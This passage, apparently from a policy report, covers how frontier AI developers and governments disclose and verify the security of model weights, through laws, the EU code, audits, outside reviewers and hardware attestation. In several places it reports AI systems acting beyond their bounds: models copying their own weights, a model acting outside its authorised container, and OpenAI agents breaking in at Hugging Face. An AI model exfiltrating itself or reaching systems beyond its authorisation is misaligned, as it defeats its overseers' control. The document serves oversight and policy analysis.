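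The August report also discloses that Anthropic has a better model than any it sells, and that the company doesn't claim to be able to stop a determined state from stealing it. Each fact is worth publishing, and a state would probably have learned both anyway. But the facts are in different chapters, and a reviewer who checked each chapter separately might not have noticed that the report identifies both a valuable target and the limits of its protection.

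### What other developers say

Other large developers have published safety policies that deal with weight security, mostly by setting goals. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons and roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. This is clearer than inventing a new label, because anyone can look up what the levels mean. But the public can't tell from a recommended level what level the company has reached.

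OpenAI's framework of April 2025 named broad types of control, such as access management and several layers of defence, without tying them to a RAND level. It said OpenAI would halt further development of models with the most dangerous capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to restrict access to such a model to a small number of experts and to protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition is an unusually frank admission that cost may limit the protection, and it makes the promise very hard to test.

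In August 2025 xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That implies much the same limit as Anthropic's, but readers have to infer that the claim doesn't cover state attackers.

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a comparison of the 2025 texts may no longer describe what each company promises.

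A company that writes a short policy for the public can leave out whatever it doesn't want to disclose, so it has nothing to redact. Anthropic can therefore look more secretive than a competitor that publishes two unredacted paragraphs, even though Anthropic's readers know that six of its ten controls have caveats. The competitor's controls may have just as many caveats, but its readers have no reason to ask about them.

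## What do laws and governments require companies to disclose?

Until recently, developers could disclose little or nothing about how they secured their model weights. California now requires the largest developers to describe publicly how they protect their weights, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Under a European Union code, developers give officials a much fuller account than the public sees. None of these texts requires a company to publish the details that would most help a thief, but they differ a good deal in who else gets to read those details.

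### California's framework

*California SB 53*, enacted in September 2025, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects and review it at least once a year. One subject is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

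The law sets no other requirements for what the framework says about protecting weights. The company doesn't have to name the attackers it means to stop, claim a security level or give evidence that its controls work. It could probably comply with a paragraph saying that it limits access to the weights, encrypts them and tests its defences.

The developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Violations can lead to civil penalties, so a developer that announced two-party control and then let engineers skip the second approval would be taking a legal risk. That risk also gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to break, even where precise ones would be harmless.

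A developer may redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. "Necessary" is a stricter test than Anthropic's policy, which allows redacting anything that could be exploited to cause harm. But the developer decides what is necessary, and the redaction rule doesn't require it to show the unredacted text to anyone. Keeping that text for five years mainly preserves evidence in case somebody investigates.

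California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence agency could copy the most dangerous model in California, and under this definition the developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody got hurt. Even then, the developer would have to connect the injury to a stolen copy running on computers it has no access to.

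The need for secrecy doesn't justify this gap. The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so filing one wouldn't reveal anything to the public, and the thief already knows about the theft. A leaked report could still warn the thief that the developer had noticed, which is a reason to guard the reports.

### New York and a bill in Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) records that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

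New York's duty on weight security is now almost word for word the same as California's, judging by the summary in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that New York borrowed California's language on transparency reports. The clearest difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. After three days the vulnerability a thief used may still be open, so an early report should probably describe what happened but include little detail about how the thief got in.

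The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would replace both laws. It would make any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights reportable, whether or not anyone was hurt. Its term "nonpublic" weights is also clearer than California's "unreleased" weights, because a company can release a model to customers without releasing its weights.

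The bill would require a yearly outside audit of whether a large developer follows its framework, and the developer would publish a redacted version. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) lists "risk-prevention mechanisms" among the permitted grounds for redacting a transparency report, a term that could cover almost any safeguard. But a new Commerce Department official could set standards for how developers justify redactions, which would give companies less discretion over what to withhold.

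The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January. Some companies dislike the general approach; Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the audits and data-sharing duties in a House proposal.

### The full account that goes to Brussels

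The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties, but companies can choose another, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The part of the code that deals with weights is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs it must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers that its defences are meant to stop. The goal has to include "non-state external threats", which the code defines as a group with:

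- skills roughly equal to those of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation
- major equipment for attacks already in place, but no existing access to the target

This is close to the criminal groups in RAND's SL3. The goal must also cover insiders, which the code defines to include senior managers and AI models that copy their own weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 does not aim to protect against anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights, so a developer that adopted ASL-3 as its goal might not satisfy the code.

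The code requires the goal to cover "other expected threat actors". It doesn't name states, but a frontier developer could hardly claim that it doesn't expect them to be interested. If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer can stop the strongest states, the code, read strictly, would require a goal that none can meet. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will have to decide how strictly to read it.

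The security rules sensibly exempt models that are less capable than one already available for download, because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

A developer must normally give the AI Office a report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report must cover the developer's Security Goal, every security measure it has in place and how those measures meet the goal. The code suggests RAND's 2024 report as one standard for comparison. A developer that replaces a measure on the code's list must justify the substitute. The developer's report must be unredacted unless a national security law that applies to the developer requires redactions.

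The developer has to publish only a summary, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks. It can remove anything that would weaken its defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, this rule doesn't require the developer to mark what it removed or explain why. The European public may therefore know less than Californians about what was removed, although European officials know far more about the contents.

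A developer must report a theft of weights to the AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if no one was hurt. The first report has to describe the chain of events but not the root cause. The full analysis goes in a final report, due up to 60 days after the developer has taken corrective measures. This order is sensible because the developer should have closed the thief's route by then.

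| | California's SB 53 | EU code | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A framework with explained redactions | A summary, where necessary | A framework and a redacted audit report |
| Who sees the full account | Nobody automatically | The AI Office | Licensed outside verifiers, for the largest developers |
| When a theft of weights is reportable | If it causes death or injury | In every case | In every case |

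### What governments know and keep to themselves

Governments also have their own knowledge of how states steal technology, which developers could use. In December 2025 Congress used the yearly defence authorisation act to order the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025). The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI technologies, the parts of the supply chain that would most help a hostile state, and ways to detect and recover from attacks.

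The NSA's director must publish the guidance and share it with agencies, researchers and companies as the director sees fit, "at unclassified or classified levels". The law therefore allows a public version but doesn't require one, and it sets no deadline. The agency has published some related advice, including March 2026 guidance on AI supply chain risks, described in CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). If the agency has written separate guidance on theft by states, it may have shared that guidance only with people with security clearances.

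A bill in the House would draw a clearer line. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" after visiting developers' facilities, interviewing experts and reviewing industry documents. The bill would allow three versions of the final report:

- **A classified annex.** The playbook's detailed methods and intelligence assessments could also be classified.
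- **An unclassified version** for relevant people, including those in private companies.
- **A public version.**

The middle version is for information that is unclassified but should not be released to everyone, like Safeguards Information at nuclear plants. It would be useful in an AI company, where many of the engineers who configure the defences probably have no clearance. The public version would help universities, smaller firms and anyone trying to judge whether a developer's claims are plausible.

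A similar Senate bill would require unclassified best practices with an optional classified annex, according to Congress.wiki's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*. Neither bill was law in early 2026, and any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse. The defence bill for the next fiscal year, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had not become law by 8 December. It includes a new intelligence act, which could change the NSA's instructions again.

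The executive branch has relied more on private arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The NSA will run classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to plan for up to 30 days of government access. There is good reason to classify some of the results, because a foreign agency that learned an unreleased model had scored unusually well at hacking would know which weights to steal first.

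Arrangements with no published rules are harder for the public to judge than secret measures under a public law, because with those, people at least know who is responsible and what the measures are supposed to achieve. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

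Classified advice could also leave the EU's AI Office unaware of a weakness. If the NSA warned an American developer about a weakness and classified the warning, American law might prevent the developer from including the weakness in its report to the AI Office. The EU code's exception for national security would allow the omission.

### Letters and subpoenas

Politicians and regulators can also ask companies for information directly. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Anthropic about three cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but Casar (2026) sent a second letter in September, calling the reply insufficient and complaining that the company had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions.

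Some of the questions bear directly on weight security, although the incidents weren't thefts of weights. Casar asked how many times in the past year a model inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container (the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in), and which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

These two questions deserve different answers. The number of incidents would be of little use to a thief, and the public could learn a good deal from it about how well Anthropic controls its models. A list of reachable systems would help an intruder, human or AI, who already had a foothold to work out where to go next. Anthropic had good reason to expect that anything it sent would become public, since Casar's September letter links to Anthropic's first reply. It could have published the number and offered to discuss the list in private.

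It is harder to decide whether companies should disclose logs. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour in all three incidents. Casar answered that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. That objection is fair, but raw logs can contain addresses, login details and signs of what the monitoring system misses. Someone outside the company needs to read the logs, but that doesn't require making them public.

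A letter from one member of Congress has no legal force, so Anthropic could choose which questions to answer. A subpoena is legally binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer of 2026. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. To look for deception, investigators have to compare a company's public claims with its internal records, so the FTC could obtain the details that the company redacted from its published reports.

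The government can also require disclosures from companies it buys from. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence secretary create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### What keeps these documents from the public

The American Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It has no general exemption for details of a company's security, so an agency that wants to withhold them has to use a narrower exemption, such as those for properly classified information, records that another law protects, some law enforcement records, and trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

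The commercial exemption is broad. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a long-standing test under which an agency usually had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm in order to withhold information. Information can now qualify if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The exemption could therefore protect an AI company's alarm thresholds, but also an embarrassing failure to install a lock, since the company keeps both private.

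Material that the FTC obtains by subpoena in an investigation has stronger protection, because the commission's own statute exempts it from public requests. The commission can still give it to Congress or use it in court. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, so the public can't use it to demand a company's letters from a member's office, but the member can usually publish them.

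California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models, and certain whistleblower reports from public records requests. The exemption has no end date and no exception for weaknesses that the developer has since fixed, whereas the American rules for nuclear and transport secrets both allow some information to be released over time. California's exemption covers a five-year-old report on a closed data centre in the same way as a report on last week's break-in, even though it would be reasonable for a historian or journalist to read the older one.

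From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed and the figures combined. There are only a few large developers, so even an anonymous description could identify one of them, and the office will have to either say very little or risk revealing too much. Because of the injury condition, the summary may also list no thefts of weights in a year when several took place.

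These exemptions are broad enough for a company to hide poor security. That is tolerable where an official reads the full text and can order the company to fix problems, because the public can then rely on the official instead of the company. In California, however, people outside the company will often see only the public version. Requiring developers to send the redacted passages on weight security to a small state office would solve much of this problem, but it would also make that office a target for theft.

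### One break-in, several companies

A thief who wants to compare the defences of five developers normally has to break into five companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company has a 2 percent chance each year of having its full security plan stolen, and that the break-ins are independent. The chance that all five plans are stolen in the same year is about one in 300 million. If all five companies also send their plans to one government office that has a 3 percent chance of being breached each year, that chance rises to at least 3 percent.

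The thief would also learn things that no single plan reveals, such as which supplier all five companies share. The AI Office could soon hold a file like this. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's security chapter assumed its rules would cover 5 to 15 companies.

Something similar has already happened in the chemical industry. Until July 2023, American law required high-risk chemical plants to send the government assessments of their weaknesses and plans for their security. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, kept these in an online system, which intruders broke into in January 2024. The data was encrypted, and CISA announced in June that it had found no evidence that any was taken, but it warned that the intruders might have had access to the assessments and plans. The law had already expired when the break-in happened, so CISA was still holding the files even though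 it could no longer use them to make plants fix anything.

Files about people are at risk too. In 2015 the U.S. Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for a clearance or similar vetting. If governments begin to vet the staff who guard frontier weights, stolen files on those staff would help a foreign intelligence agency decide whom to approach.

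A central file is worth the risk only if officials use it to improve security. In the example, the file raises each company's yearly chance of losing its plan from 2 percent to about 5 percent. If a thief with the plan is 10 percentage points more likely to steal the weights, the file adds about 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a theft. Officials could easily reduce the chance by more than that if they find serious weaknesses and make companies repair them.

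The AI Office can also limit how much sensitive information it stores. The EU code requires developers to give the office "access" to their reports through a secure channel, which may allow officials to read the most sensitive pages without keeping a copy. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Developers must keep their own records for years, so the office could delete a report and ask for it again later.

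The risk of a leak also rises with the number of people who read the reports. The same drafting experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. If all of them could read every report, the earlier rate of 1 percent per person per year would make the chance of at least one leak in a year 63 percent. With ten readers, it would be about 10 percent. But checking the defences of a dozen companies takes considerable expertise, and ten readers may not have enough.

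## How can outsiders check security that they cannot read about?

In November 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued from public information that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Two Anthropic employees replied, but the two sides never agreed, partly because Anthropic couldn't discuss the evidence that might have settled the question.

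### A dispute about who counts as an insider

The security of Claude's weights depends partly on other companies, which own many of the computers that run it. Habryka inferred from the regions where customers can use Claude that copies of the weights are stored in many Amazon and Google data centres. Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host Claude too. Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of the three hosts ordered staff to take the weights, those staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, which would make the weights extremely hard to protect.

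Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year at about 6 percent. Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised something in its policy that it probably couldn't deliver, but didn't call the company's choice reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, said the threat was out of scope because the policy had excluded "sophisticated insiders" since May 2025. He thought anyone with authorised access could be an insider, including someone at a partner company, and cited a CISA definition that seemed to support this.

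Habryka had asked several people outside Anthropic, and none read the word that way. Habryka estimated that the broad reading left 2,000 to 3,000 people outside Anthropic's promise, while most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. But the policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", and many more people may have that access. Karnofsky said he had meant the smaller group and didn't know why the policy used the wider wording.

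With that concession, the attackers Anthropic promised to stop again include a data centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to read the weights. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but he wasn't confident.

Anthropic could have settled part of this dispute at almost no risk by stating whether its definition of "insider" includes a cloud company's staff, since the answer would not help a thief. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in early December 2026, mentions "malicious employees and other insiders" without defining the other insiders.

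The number of people at each host who can reach the machines is a little more sensitive, though a rough total would be far less useful to a thief than names or locations. The hardest part to check is whether the controls would stop those people, because somebody has to examine or test them, and the full results would be dangerous to publish. Habryka accepted that more detail could help attackers, but remained sceptical "given just your word". He had sent Anthropic much the same argument a month or two before publishing it, as a researcher might with a software flaw.

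Several kinds of checker could give outsiders more than the company's word.

| Who checks | What they can see | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor working to a standard | A sample of records and controls | That the company passed, and roughly what the audit covered |
| An external reviewer | The unredacted report, and answers to questions | A written opinion, including whether the redactions are reasonable |
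| A government inspector with a security clearance | The site, the security plans and the results of mock attacks | Usually a short summary |
| An employee | The unredacted report, and how people really work | Nothing, unless somebody objects in public |

### Certificates and audits

Companies in many industries hire an auditor to check their security against a common standard, such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2. An ISO 27001 audit leads to a certificate, and a SOC 2 audit leads to a report that customers can usually read if they agree to keep it confidential. Passing is some evidence that a company does the basics, such as cancelling people's access when they leave. But these standards are meant for ordinary businesses, so passing is little evidence that the company could resist an intelligence agency. The company also chooses which systems the audit covers, and could leave out the ones that matter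 most.

Auditors usually check samples, which reveal common failures more reliably than rare ones. This is a problem because a thief may need only one failure. If engineers requested access to the weights 10,000 times in a year, and 1 percent of those requests skipped the second approval, an auditor who checked 25 requests at random would have only a 22 percent chance of finding any of the 100 violations. To have a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to check about 300.

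The field doesn't yet have agreed methods for auditing AI companies' security. Industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked the field's needs for *AI Security Priorities* and put developing such methods seventh in importance. They ranked specifications for top-tier security testing, in which a friendly team attacks the system, second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, and two of them own shares in it. The paper discloses these ties, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether they had affected the recommendations.

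Anthropic promises to have outsiders review, roughly once a year, whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could confirm that the company gave the unredacted risk report to 200 employees, as the policy requires, without assessing whether the security it describes is any good.

### An outside reader with the full report

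An external reviewer reads the unredacted document and comments on it publicly. Anthropic's policy says the company will work towards doing this routinely, but makes it compulsory only if a risk report meets two conditions:

- **It covers a "highly capable" model.** The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.
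- **It is "significantly redacted".** The missing information must be something that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, and readers must be unable to judge the conclusions without it.

Anthropic could therefore redact everything about weight security in a report on less capable models without having to show the redacted material to an outsider. The trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review at any time. It had not asked for one on the August 2026 report when thezvi wrote about it, and thezvi thought the trust should at least ask for one next time.

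The reviewer receives the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Without revealing the redacted content, the reviewer must judge the evidence and reasoning and say what kind of material is missing, whether the stated reasons for removing it are right, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they matter to any disagreement with the report. Confidentiality rules cover details such as a model's size and design, but otherwise the reviewer can publish any concerns, including about how Anthropic handled the review.

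METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has shown that an outside reviewer can check material withheld from the public. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. Anthropic had cited intellectual property for four of them, and METR thought that label was appropriate, although one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons". METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons", which describes the passage more fully without helping an attacker.

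METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not greatly improve public understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could safely have published some of the information in one of them. Members of the public still can't read the passages, but they now have an outside opinion on whether they are missing anything important.

Access to private material can also expose mistakes. Later in the spring, METR examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that AI could automate research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an internal review, some results from monitoring the pace of its own research, and the questions from a staff survey. The report had said that none of the 16 people surveyed thought the model met Anthropic's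 threshold, but METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this and relied partly on other evidence.

Anthropic could have redacted METR's review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. If Anthropic had redacted anything, METR would have been free to say so. METR said it wanted to move towards reviews that the company can redact but not block. Reviewing one section of the report took about nine weeks from the official start to publication.

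No known published review has examined Anthropic's defences against human thieves in this way. In its sabotage review, METR did consider whether Claude Opus 4.6 might copy itself out of the company, and agreed that this added little risk. But that conclusion depends partly on the model's abilities and goals, so it doesn't show that the same defences would stop a spy. Anthropic also didn't ask METR to comment on any of the redactions in the February report.

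A review of weight security would also need different experts. Anthropic's policy requires external reviewers to have experience testing AI for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, but doesn't mention network or building security. METR left one claim about automated research largely uninvestigated because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity.

### Reviewers who move in

Someone who reads only a report won't find out if staff routinely ignore a control it describes. Anthropic has begun to let some evaluators work inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's in October 2026. The company wanted outsiders to examine evidence it couldn't publish and make their conclusions public.

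The METR team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. This is close to the arrangement METR said in the spring that it wanted.

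Six outside reviewers would make a leak only slightly more likely. At the earlier rate, the chance of a leak from the 200 employees who read the full risk report is already 87 percent a year, and six more readers would raise it by less than one percentage point. A company that trusts 200 staff with a document can't convincingly say that a handful of carefully chosen reviewers would make it unsafe. That objection is stronger for secrets that only five people know.

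Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. The tasks listed in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) include testing models and their safeguards, but not weight security. There are no standards yet for what such evaluators should be able to see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to soften its criticism of that company.

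OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called them good choices but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, and described this as a possible retreat. These schemes are voluntary, so a company can narrow them when they become inconvenient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law to cover auditing and embedded evaluators.

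### Inspectors with security clearances

Government inspectors could do several things that private reviewers can't. They could compare a company's defences with classified knowledge of how foreign states attack. With the right legal powers, they could enter a cloud company's data centre as well as the developer's offices, and somebody would need access to both to settle Habryka's dispute. They could also order repairs.

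The public would have to rely mostly on summaries, but even a short summary can be informative. Suppose a government announces that its teams made ten realistic attempts to reach a developer's weights last year and that all ten failed. This gives a thief no useful detail and is much better evidence of security than a certificate. It isn't proof, because ten attempts that each had a 26 percent chance of success would all fail about one time in twenty. The government would also need to say roughly how skilled the teams were, since ten failures by amateurs would be very weak evidence.

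Inspection has its own weaknesses. Inspectors of AI companies could face the same industry pressure over costs as the American nuclear regulator. Few people both hold a security clearance and understand well how developers train and run frontier models. A clearance from one government may also mean little to another. An American inspector's approval might reassure Congress, but a European regulator would have less reason to accept it, particularly without seeing the evidence.

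### Employees who can object

Employees know things that an inspector on a two-day visit may miss, such as which rules staff break when a deadline is close. Anthropic uses this knowledge as a check by giving at least 200 staff the full risk report. Until July 2026 it promised to give the report to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely. Other cleared staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Restricting the full report makes a leak less likely, but it also makes it less likely that someone who would recognise a false statement will read it.

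Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously to their choice of at least two recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect people from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public, so outsiders who hear nothing have to assume that things are going well.

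A lack of objections is good evidence that a report is accurate only if its readers feel free to object. If a report contains a misleading claim about security, and each of its 200 readers independently has a 2 percent chance of noticing it and objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 98 percent. If fear of losing their jobs makes each reader a tenth as likely to object, that chance falls to 33 percent. Outsiders would hear no objection far more often, and couldn't tell that the silence had become weaker evidence.

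### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't say what the three had shared.

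The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

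Either account could be true, or both could be partly true. A company that guards dangerous models has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even well-meaning ones, but it could use the same rule to get rid of critics. The public can't tell which happened here, because the evidence is the information that OpenAI says is sensitive. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this information concerned the protection of weights, but a dispute about weight security would be at least as hard to judge from outside.

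Whoever is right, the case can damage oversight, because employees at any developer who read about it may become more careful about what they tell outside reviewers, who depend on frank answers. A company could reduce this effect by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, which staff may discuss which subjects with the reviewer. If it later accused someone of breaking the agreement, an independent person with access to the messages could publish a finding on whether the accusation was correct, without disclosing the messages' contents.

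### Letting the hardware answer

All these checks ask the public to trust somebody's judgement. Attestation can replace part of that trust with cryptographic evidence from hardware about what software it is running and in what state. For weights on a rented computer, the process works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the cloud company, and keeps the key on a separate server.
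2. When a machine at the cloud company needs the weights, it asks the server for the key. The server sends it a random number that it will never use again.
3. The machine's processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which would change if anyone altered the software. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key held inside the chip.
4. The server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and compares the fingerprint with the approved version. The random number proves that the evidence is new.
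5. If everything matches, the server sends the key in a form that only the approved software on that machine can open.

The machine then decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, so the cloud company can own and maintain the machine without its staff being able to read the weights. The developer could publish this whole design because, following Kerckhoffs's principle, its security depends on the keys. An outsider could check the signed evidence without learning where the building is, who works there or what triggers the alarms.

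This technology would answer much of Habryka's argument if it worked perfectly. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on running models this way, but that most of the paper's recommendations weren't standard practice in data centres. The technology is also weakest against the attacker in the dispute, a company that owns the machine. Someone who extracts the secret key from a chip can sign false evidence, and the machine's owner has more time and better equipment for extracting it than almost anyone else.

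The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is an attempt to make such checks routine. It lets a developer set conditions that a customer's or cloud company's hardware must meet before it can decrypt the weights, and lets the developer withdraw permission later. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that anyone can download a demonstration and run 91 tests. But the demonstration runs on an ordinary computer with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and the tests skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Passing them shows that the program follows its own rules, but doesn't show that any real hardware is secure.

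OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on real hardware, including an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. That is encouraging, but far from protecting a frontier model. An H100 has about 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would need at least 25 of them, and the developer would also have to protect the connections between them. OPAQUE acknowledges the problem of stolen hardware keys but doesn't claim to solve it.

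Other hardware will take longer. *AI Security Priorities* ranks wider use of protected computing fourth in importance for the field, and ranks a tamper-proof module made specifically to hold weights eighth. That module still has to be designed.

### Evidence for a rival

Attestation could be most useful between governments that don't trust each other. If the United States and China agreed to limits on dangerous models, each would want to know that the other was keeping its weights secure, since a restricted model could be stolen by someone not bound by the agreement. But neither would want to show the other its defences. One commenter on Habryka's post called bad security "the poor man's auditing agreement", because a worried government could steal a model and test it, but admitted that this was a terrible solution.

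*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes better methods. Two states could agree on a test program and run it inside a protected area of a chip, so that both see the result without seeing each other's secrets. They could also confirm roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in different places. Similar evidence could show a rival that a machine releases weights only to approved software, without exposing the site.

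But both sides would have to trust the chip. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American, and a Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether the American government could obtain the companies' signing keys. Attestation also doesn't cover machines that don't take part, so a state could prove that one copy of a model is locked to approved hardware while keeping another copy elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, and that existing chips might not withstand a well-funded state. They thought physical inspections could often make up for missing technology and could start immediately. Inspecting a site to count its chips is easier than inspecting how it protects its weights, because a rival's inspectors would learn the layout and routines of a building that their own intelligence agency might want to break into.

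## How can weight security be discussed without giving away exploitable detail?

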